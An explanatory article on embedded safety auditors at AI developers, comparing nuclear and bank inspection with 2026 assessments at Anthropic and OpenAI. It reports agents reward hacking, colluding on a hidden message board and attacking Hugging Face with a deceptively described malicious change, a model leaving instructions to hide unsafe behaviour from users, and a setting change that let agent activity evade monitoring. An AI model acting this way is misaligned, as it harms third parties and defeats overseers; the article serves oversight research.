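# Resident safety auditors inside AI companies: their independence and the consistency of their assessments

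## What a resident auditor is and why one would sit inside an AI company

A resident auditor works inside an organisation, the host, for a long or open-ended period to check its safety, and answers to a body outside it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, and American bank supervisors keep permanent teams at the largest banks. In 2026 two frontier AI developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), Anthropic and OpenAI, let outside specialists into their offices to examine how they run their own models. The chief executives of both have since promised more access of this kind. The AI industry uses the term "embedded assessors" for outside evaluators who stay for a few days as well as those who stay indefinitely. "Assessor" alone means anyone who inspects and rates safety, resident or visiting.

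Developers already face other kinds of checking. In a periodic audit, an outsider visits on a schedule, compares records and practices with a standard, and writes a report. Nobody from outside is watching between visits. In a remote model test, an evaluator sends tasks to a model over the internet and studies its responses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluation of frontier models has taken this remote form. The evaluator learns a good deal about the model but very little about the company. The developer's own safety team sees far more, but its members work for the managers whose decisions they examine.

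A resident auditor is meant to have the safety team's view of the company and an outsider's freedom to report on it. Charnock and colleagues set the standard at employee-like access, meaning access to systems, documents and colleagues comparable to that of company staff doing similar work.

### Who employs the resident

The NRC's resident inspectors are government officials who work for the regulator. The *Resident Inspector Program* began as a trial in 1974 and now places them at operating nuclear plants, reactors under construction and some fuel facilities. They walk through the plant to check the condition of the equipment, watch maintenance and tests, read the records of how the operator corrected earlier faults, respond to events and receive allegations. Their assessments go into public reports every quarter. Federal regulation gives them the right to be on site, so the operator cannot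 make them leave.

In the AI arrangements of 2026, an outside organisation supplied the assessor under an agreement with the developer. The first such organisation was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems to find where they would fail, and METR published an account in March 2026. Three weeks is too short to count as residency, but Anthropic's chief executive has since spoken of "ongoing access" for an outside team.

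The US Federal Aviation Administration lets certain employees of an aircraft manufacturer determine, on the agency's behalf, that a design meets the rules. The manufacturer pays their salaries. They stretch the definition of a resident auditor because they answer to the regulator for these determinations and to the company for everything else.

Who employs the auditor matters most when the auditor has bad news. A plant operator cannot dismiss a federal inspector, but a developer can let an auditor's contract lapse, and a manufacturer decides whether to promote an auditor it employs.

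Assessors use the same terms whoever employs them. A finding is a recorded conclusion that something is unsafe, inadequate or out of line with a rule or promise. Its significance rating grades how serious it is, which determines what happens next. An attestation is a formal statement in which the host confirms something an auditor learned informally, for instance in a corridor conversation. The host may also ask for redaction, the removal of confidential material before a report appears. Escalation means taking an unresolved concern to a higher authority inside or outside the host. Most of these steps involve judgement, and two competent people can rate the same weakness differently. The assessor effect is the part of a rating that depends on who did the assessing. One way to look for it is a back-check, an independent repeat of part of the assessment.

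### What there is to inspect

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. The developer saves copies along the way, called checkpoints. Much of the later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in an artificial setting and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. But a model can also earn reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task, which developers call reward hacking.

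An agent is an AI model that uses software tools, writes and runs code, opens files and works through many steps without a person approving each one. Developers use agents, often running on unreleased models, in their own research, coding and operations, which is called internal AI use. According to Charnock and colleagues, agents inside a developer may work under fewer restrictions than the versions sold to the public, and may have access to model weights, the code that runs safety tests and the systems that start new training runs.

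Developers use two kinds of safeguard to keep such an agent from doing serious damage. The first is containment, in which the developer runs the agent in a sandbox (a closed computing environment with few connections to anything else) and limits its permissions. The second is monitoring, in which software, often another AI model, reads the record of what agents do and flags suspicious conduct for review. Running the best monitor on everything costs too much, so developers tend to use cheap monitors for most activity and save the strong ones for activity they judge riskier. Someone who only exchanges messages with the finished model can't see gaps in that sorting.

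### How the proposal reached AI

METR staff raised the idea early, in an online exchange about why no outside body was auditing Anthropic. They mentioned having a METR employee inside a developer to observe its processes as one thing the developer could allow short of a full evaluation. They thought developers' reluctance to share access was a bigger obstacle than METR's own shortage of people.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues for government supervision, by which he means that officials can gather non-public information from a company outside any formal investigation and have discretion to act on what they learn. He takes the model from banking, where supervisors read internal risk assessments, interview employees at all levels, look at new products before they reach the market and require changes. For AI, he would have the law forbid certain activities,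 such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The supervisors would begin with regular reports and could go on to observe internal meetings, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. One advantage he names is that they could learn of advances a developer has not yet announced and see how developers use AI tools themselves.

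Wills's full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), recommends supervision only when no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reaches a similar position by criticising legal thresholds. Several proposed laws would have applied to models trained with more than a given amount of computation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in California's vetoed bill SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose regulating large developers as companies, with annual spending on AI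 research as one possible trigger, and examining their procedures and activities as a whole. The paper leaves open what inspectors would do, but a rule about a company's conduct needs someone in a position to observe that conduct.

Michael Bennett then drew out two features of Wills's argument under the name "dedicated continuous supervision". Supervision is dedicated when particular staff follow one company for long enough to know its people, its technical quirks and how it thinks about risk. It is continuous when those staff receive information all the time, as well as from occasional deep examinations. They need not be based in the company's offices, and Bennett calls the popular picture of officials stationed there "powerful but somewhat misleading".

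By August 2026 the idea had spread to arms control. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors in each other's AI laboratories to enforce an agreed slowdown. Under this "Whole-Lab Inspection", they would walk the premises, question staff and have read-only access to company communications, work logs, code and records of computer use. Like the NRC's inspectors, they would be government officials, but they would answer to a rival state and would look mainly for forbidden research rather than judge whether permitted research was safe.

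The commentary compares this to American and Russian inspectors counting warheads at each other's bases, but deciding whether a training job breaks a limit on post-training takes more interpretation than counting warheads. Inspectors at AI companies would also rely on the companies' own logs, which can be incomplete. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated a 2026 incident at OpenAI, they estimated that about a tenth of agent activity was missing from the transcripts. These problems don't rule the proposal out, but no trial has yet tested its claim that inspectors could robustly verify fine-grained limits.

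In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues built on other proposals from that year, which had begun to identify technical priorities and pilot methods for embedded assessments. They discuss what a developer and an evaluator must settle beforehand, including what the assessment will cover, how long it will last and how to make its findings public. They recommend that developers begin immediately with internal monitoring, the security controls on internal agents, and model alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend.

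### The argument for presence

Much of the argument for a resident auditor rests on timing. Outside tests have mostly taken place shortly before a public release, but by then the developer may have been using the model internally for some time, and some models never go on sale. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment and that pre-deployment testing is therefore an inadequate way to manage the risk.

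The same difficulty arises during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 model, which voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated 2% of the time at first and over 20% of the time later in reinforcement learning. They add that signs of scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing another goal, may grow during training and then disappear because the model has learned to leave them out of its written reasoning or phrase them innocently. A tester who receives only the last checkpoint would then find nothing, while one who also had the earlier checkpoints could compare them. This is a reason to give assessors access to the training process, but they could have that access remotely, so it does not by itself justify a resident auditor.

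Frequent changes to a developer's internal systems are a reason to place an auditor inside the company. Developers keep giving internal agents new tools and permissions, altering their monitors and starting new kinds of work. A copy of these systems built for an outside tester would go out of date, and the tester would have trouble confirming that it had ever matched the original. METR's visit to Anthropic revealed a flaw that a copy might miss. Changing one setting in an agent's software environment caused the company's systems to misidentify the agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

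Companies can also game oversight. The more predictable a report or inspection date is, the more easily a company can meet the letter of the requirement while neglecting its purpose, for instance by tidying documents beforehand. An assessor who can ask for anything relevant at any time is harder to prepare for, and one who also sits among the staff can compare what the company has written with what people do. Bennett makes a version of this point about supervision, but concedes that he does not know which features make an industry prone to gaming or whether AI has them. Banking has a long record of gaming, while the case for expecting it in AI rests mainly on the size of the financial incentive.

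Charnock and colleagues also expect residents to speed up the response to accidents. An assessor who already has a contract, a working login and some knowledge of the systems can start investigating without waiting for lawyers and administrators.

### Whether the auditor needs a desk

Most of these advantages come from the right to see things and from seeing them continuously, rather than from being on site, so Bennett objects to dwelling on residence. Nuclear inspectors need to be at the plant because the pumps and valves are there. In banking almost everything is on a computer, and regulators differ on whether to work on site. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners at the largest banks, while British regulators tend not to. Bennett expects AI to resemble banking.

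He makes one exception, for examinations of a model's inner workings. These require access to the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable assets, so he would keep this work on the developer's premises for security. Supporters of embedded assessment agree with him on this. Giving an outside organisation deep remote access means sending it login credentials over the internet, and its defences may be weaker than the developer's. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for publicly available models, and had later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works on the developer's machines in the developer's building avoids much of this risk.

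The remaining disagreement is about how much context an assessor gains by working on site. Charnock and colleagues accept that an embedded assessor could work remotely, as some of a developer's own employees do, but they expect more from assessors on site, who can attend meetings and ask an engineer a question in passing. This expectation is reasonable, but they do not compare on-site and remote assessors doing the same work. They also note that staff who know an assessor is present may censor themselves or move delicate conversations to channels the assessor cannot read. The evidence so far supports placing assessors on site for the most sensitive technical work. For other work, it supports giving them broad, continuous rights to information, and being on site is a convenience of unknown value.

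### What presence costs

A resident auditor sees and hears things nobody meant to share. Charnock and colleagues list overheard conversations, systems outside the agreed scope, and concerns that employees have not raised with their managers. Much of a developer's advantage is also its engineers' tacit knowledge of how to approach problems, which redaction cannot remove from an auditor's memory.

The usual protections are escorts, company laptops, limits on what leaves the building, and a cooling-off period after the posting, during which the auditor may not work for the host or, in some schemes, its competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest that under strict enough terms, an assessor might be less of a danger to trade secrets than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly. AI Frontiers goes further, arguing that the secrets are hardly secret now, since staff move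 between companies and a determined state could steal the rest. That argument may satisfy a government weighing a treaty, but it will not reassure a developer worried about a commercial rival. The ease of theft is also as much a reason to tighten security as to admit auditors.

Legal exposure is harder to remove by design. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could also order a developer to hand over an embedded assessor's notes. While the arrangement stays voluntary, only the developers that agree to it bear this burden.

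Hosting also takes staff time, because someone has to vet the assessors, issue equipment, supervise access to sensitive systems and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues think the relative strain will be greater for the evaluators, because few organisations are qualified to do the work and each person they post to a developer leaves one fewer to test models before release. A long posting also risks capture, in which overseers drift towards the interests or outlook of those they oversee.

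### How far nuclear power and banking are a guide

Bennett argues that only nuclear power and finance have adopted the full version of dedicated continuous supervision partly because it is expensive. It makes sense where failures do great damage and there are few companies to supervise. He counts 54 nuclear plants in the United States, eight bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's most intensive supervision, and between three and six American companies at the frontier of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the last figure at five to ten. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of its eight companies. At that rate, even ten AI developers would need only 150 to 200 assessors, which is a small number for a government. It would still be a large number for the field, since one person carried out its first embedded assessment.

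AI companies also resemble other supervised industries in their opacity. Wills observes that supervision has taken hold where private companies know more than the government about a complicated and changing technology, which describes AI developers well. The comparison of stakes is less secure, because Bennett assumes that AI risks are at least of a similar order to those in nuclear power and finance. Bennett also warns against assuming that these regimes exist for good reasons. Reactor accidents frighten the public, so politics may partly explain why nuclear inspection is so intensive.

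Auditors in AI companies also have different powers from inspectors in older industries. NRC inspectors and bank examiners act under law, and no one in American meat production may slaughter an animal for food unless a federal inspector is present. The AI arrangements of 2026 were based only on agreements. Evidence from the older industries about what inspectors can find therefore applies to AI better than evidence about what they can force companies to do.

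The comparison with nuclear power and banking fails most seriously on measurement. Nuclear engineers estimate core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that would damage a reactor's core. Banks calculate value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should stay within over a given period at a given level of probability. People argue about both figures, but each field has a shared measure. AI has no equivalent, and Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is considerable uncertainty and disagreement about how to identify and measure frontier risks. They treat reducing that uncertainty as perhaps the chief task of regulation for now, and Bennett concludes that the lack of a standard favours flexible supervisors over fixed rules. Both points are fair, but an assessor who discovers that a monitor has been missing a tenth of agent activity still has no accepted scale for judging how dangerous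 that is, and a colleague with the same access and evidence could reasonably reach a different answer.

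## On-site assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

By early December 2026, outside assessors had published results from three assessments inside AI companies, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. None took longer than about three weeks. Over the autumn both companies signed up assessors for further work, and one of those arrangements comes close to residency.

### The spring pilot at Anthropic

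METR's three-week visit to Anthropic was a red-teaming exercise, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's consent to find where it fails. On 26 March 2026, METR reported that its employee had found several previously unknown weaknesses.

This kind of exercise can show that weaknesses exist, but not how many remain. METR's employee attacked only some of the systems, and one person's search does not provide an estimate of how often the monitors miss bad behaviour in ordinary use. The pilot mainly showed that a developer could let an outsider attack its live internal systems and learn something from the results.

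The pilot also supplied evidence for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider study of internal agents at several developers. The participating companies, which the podcaster Robert Wiblin names as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, shared internal models and non-public information. METR investigated whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). METR concluded that internal agents at the time plausibly had all three.

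The Anthropic pilot is relevant to opportunity. METR had no comparable exercise inside the other three companies, so its view of their safeguards depended more on what those companies chose to tell it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident at OpenAI led to the next published assessment. In the second week of July 2026, the company ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the specified way, so many agents had impossible tasks. These agents tended to look for another way to pass, a behavior closely related to reward hacking.

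OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. By 13 July they had posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judges that they attacked mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

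About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a pre-release test would probably have missed that model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

OpenAI let in three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They planned to stay from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had put its data together, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to settle these and run more experiments. In their second report, they pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts, the records of what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. METR published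 the final report on 26 August. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

The extra days improved the result. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was part of an agent's name. A report written after two days could have repeated that mistake. However, the investigators had no right to return and could do so only because OpenAI invited them.

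The volume of material caused the most trouble. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). The three investigators could not read that much, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but short excerpts were hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR wrote that in practice the investigators had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

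The investigators disclosed errors made by their analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected there were other errors they had not caught.

They also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were biased, often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description attached. The summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the episode, and it suggested that the summary might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

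The investigators also had to consider whether the analysis agents were lying to them, because GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. They noticed no specific lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. The errors affect some conclusions more than others. The finding on the message board's size is probably the most reliable, because OpenAI supplied a bulk copy of the board's contents. The investigators also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their data were probably responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Their account of the agents'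 reasoning is weaker, because it relies on anecdotes that the analysis agents selected and summarised.

The work was also limited by its scope. On 28 July, the day before the investigators arrived, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation of such an incident should cover. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

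The investigators spent almost all of their six days at OpenAI establishing what had happened. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents cooperated so readily, but the investigators could not pursue this because it was outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and a later intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators also could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

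METR's investigators also disclosed that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their substantive claims.

### A second test of monitoring

During this investigation, METR and Redwood were also running a separate pilot at OpenAI, with one researcher each. From 21 July to 11 August, the two researchers tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behaviour. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building.

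The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including some that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public received a broad summary on 22 October, under terms that did not let the researchers independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked.

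At both Anthropic and OpenAI, one or two outsiders took about three weeks to find weaknesses in the monitoring of internal agents. This makes it less likely that the problems at Anthropic were unique to that company. The results cannot be used to rank the two companies, because the researchers were attacking different systems. METR was also involved in both exercises, and an assessor with other methods might have found different faults, or fewer.

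### The September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

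According to Charnock and colleagues, Amodei committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement, while Altman committed OpenAI to providing access. They don't mention how long that access would last, which matters for residency.

Assessors cautiously welcomed the pledges. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier AI developer to embed outside evaluators. The signatories wanted each developer to use several organisations with different expertise, and to encourage those organisations to publish where their conclusions differed from one another's and from those of company staff. None of the 2026 assessments had yet produced such a comparison. At the end of the month, the evaluation company Apollo Research wrote in *Principles for Embedded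 Evaluations* (2026) that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

### Anthropic chooses Accenture

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, was to lead the work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, the work would cover red-teaming, alignment assessments and tests of the safeguards on Anthropic's models. Accenture's specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", and could observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and question staff.

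That remit is wider than METR's in the spring, since it covers how the company makes decisions as well as how its systems perform. But when the partnership was announced, Anthropic said that the details of how the work would run were "still being worked out". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, which suggests a long relationship but does not show how many assessors will be at Anthropic at any time. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects Accenture to do similar work for other developers.

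Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work, and the two companies already had a joint business group, as the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out.

### METR returns to Anthropic

METR's second posting at Anthropic is much closer to the usual idea of a resident. On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools and systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that this access was broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can look at Anthropic's models, safety practices, risk management and incidents, and can publish without the company's approval, though Anthropic may ask for limited redactions.

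According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners.

It also set out three tiers of outside assessor. Assessors in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval. Those in the top tier have access close to an employee's, and in October METR was the only organisation in it. The coverage did not indicate which tier Accenture would be in.

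METR was also doing other work with Anthropic at the time. It had begun investigating incidents in which Claude models got out of test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations. It also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, one on 20 October about misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on 5 November about the risks of automating AI research. These reviews cannot be assumed to be the resident team's first output, because METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports externally since October 2025, well before the residency began, and does not attribute the new reviews to the residency in its list of publications. In late November that list still contained no report specifically about the residency.

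### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI took longer to name its assessors. While it was still finalising contracts, it dismissed three employees who, according to a spokesperson, had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed this.

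On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It presented the programme partly as a way to meet its commitments under a September White House accord.

Apollo's assignment is the best documented. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether its models could covertly act against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo will test:

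- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during OpenAI's internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detectability. If a model could conceal its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that it had never tried to misbehave. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims.

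This follows Apollo's September proposal that embedded assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. An assessor testing a definite claim knows what evidence would count against it. If two assessors tested the same claim, a reader could also see where they disagreed. However, dangers outside the chosen claims may get no attention.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what the other three organisations will do. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, both centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies to its models in post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of data. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, will analyse models during training to help with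 debugging and alignment. It will publish what it discovers, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to that of a technical consultant than an auditor.

Critics thought the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had "very narrow scopes to their access". OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

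### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

None of the other large developers appears to have named an embedded assessor by early December. Google and Meta made the most formal commitment when they signed the White House accord on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls by its newer name, SpaceXAI. The signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The promise is voluntary, and a company could keep it by commissioning a periodic audit without stationing an assessor inside.

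Google DeepMind and Meta have also shared private material with an assessor, through METR's spring study. The AI Evaluator Forum cites public statements by executives, including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as calls for embedding outside organisations.

xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support for embedded assessment. Nadella added that a handful of entities should not control the oversight. NPR does not list Microsoft among the signatories of the accord, which leaves its chief executive's remarks as its clearest position on the subject.

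### Residents and projects

The table lists the arrangements in the order in which they began or the companies announced them.

| Assessor | Host | Staff | Duration | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | 1 | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security of internal agents | Complete; account published 26 March |
| METR and Redwood | OpenAI | 2 | 21 July to 11 August | Monitoring of internal agents | Complete; summary published 22 October |
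| METR and Redwood | OpenAI | 3 | Six days between 29 July and 16 August | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | Complete; report published 26 August |
| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Not announced | Not announced; investment planned over five years | Red-teaming, alignment, safeguards, company practices | Announced 18 September, with details unsettled |
| METR | Anthropic | 6 | No end date reported | Models, safety practices, risk management, incidents | Access announced 15 October |
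| Apollo Research | OpenAI | 6 | Four months | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers | Agreement announced 16 November |
| METR | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Agreement announced 16 November |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Agreement announced 16 November |
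| Goodfire | OpenAI | Not reported | Not reported | Models' internal workings during training | Agreement announced 16 November |

Only METR's current posting at Anthropic looks fully resident. The team has a place to work, a broad subject and no reported end date, and its members answer to METR. It is still small by the standards of American bank supervision, and it is there only because Anthropic agreed to it. That could change if the United States legislates. thezvi reported in *AI #197* that, by early December, Amodei had published a second essay on what he thinks AI legislation should include and what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

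Accenture may also become a resident auditor. Anthropic has described the kind of access a resident would need, but the arrangement is better called a plan until the two companies say how many people will be on site and for how long.

The three completed assessments were fixed-term projects, and so is Apollo's, though it will last far longer than any of them. In November, the Russian outlet The Geek reported in *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* that the start date for Apollo's assessment was still unknown. What METR, Transluce and Goodfire are doing at OpenAI also seems to be project work, since each has a specific technical task and none has a general brief to watch the company. OpenAI calls all this a first phase and says further embedded engagements will follow.

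## What the auditor may see and whom the auditor may question

An assessor inside an AI company can learn from its computer systems, staff and documents. With access to all three, the assessor can compare an engineer's description of a monitor with the monitor's settings and the log of what it flagged. In 2026, AI companies and their assessors negotiated how much the assessors could see, whereas federal rules set this for inspectors in nuclear power.

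### Systems, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues count monitoring systems, sandboxes, training environments and internal models as infrastructure an assessor might examine. Direct access lets the assessor test what a safeguard does, which may differ from what its builders believe it does. METR found the misidentified agent activity at Anthropic by attacking the live system.

Training records add evidence that questioning the finished model may never reveal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions a published OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. An auditor with the training records could search for such instructions.

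Giving an auditor access to systems uses the host's computing power and engineers' time, and it brings outsiders close to the model weights. The host can also distort this evidence without lying, by choosing a well-behaved model for the auditor to test, leaving out unflattering checkpoints, or providing a cleaned-up copy of a system whose working version is full of exceptions.

Staff can tell an assessor things nobody wrote down, such as why a monitor's threshold is where it is or which alerts reviewers have learned to ignore. Charnock and colleagues suggest interviews, questionnaires and demonstrations, as well as access to meetings and messaging channels. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said of employees who help outside researchers, "They tell you what you're missing." These conversations take up working hours. The host can choose who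 takes part but can't control everything they mention, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less.

Documents such as test results, agent logs and incident reports show what the company knew and when, which people don't remember reliably. Lawyers and security staff may have to review them first, and a court could later demand the assessor's copies. The easiest way to distort this evidence is to leave something out, which can also happen by accident. At OpenAI in August, the Hugging Face investigators received a fuller set of transcripts only after they noticed gaps in the earlier data.

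Comparing records, models and interviews can expose such gaps, but only if these sources are reasonably independent of one another. If a host supplies the records of one training run, provides access to the resulting model and approves interviews with the engineers who worked on it, the evidence may agree perfectly while the assessor still knows nothing about any other run.

Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, assessors would receive any further information they asked for unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, and the developer would have to share that reason with them.

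### A legal right and a negotiated one

An American nuclear operator has little say in what a resident inspector sees. Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a licence holder to let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities. The licence holder must give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once they have passed the usual checks for identity, security and radiation safety. It must also give them an office. The inspector doesn't need the operator's prior agreement on which pumps to look at or which claims to test.

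By contrast, Apollo's access at OpenAI is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, according to UA.News. Within those limits, Apollo is to receive relevant code and datasets, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and whatever reasoning OpenAI has kept. It can also query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable.

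Each of these grounds is reasonable, but OpenAI decides when they apply. An assessor who cannot see a document has no good way to tell whether a security objection to sharing it is genuine, so the right to talk about refusals is valuable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency", which lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential to the pilot.

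The evaluation nonprofit Transluce was due to begin a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and to their unedited written reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff can request more access during the pilot and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will be able to judge the refusals, though the list can include only what the assessors knew to request.

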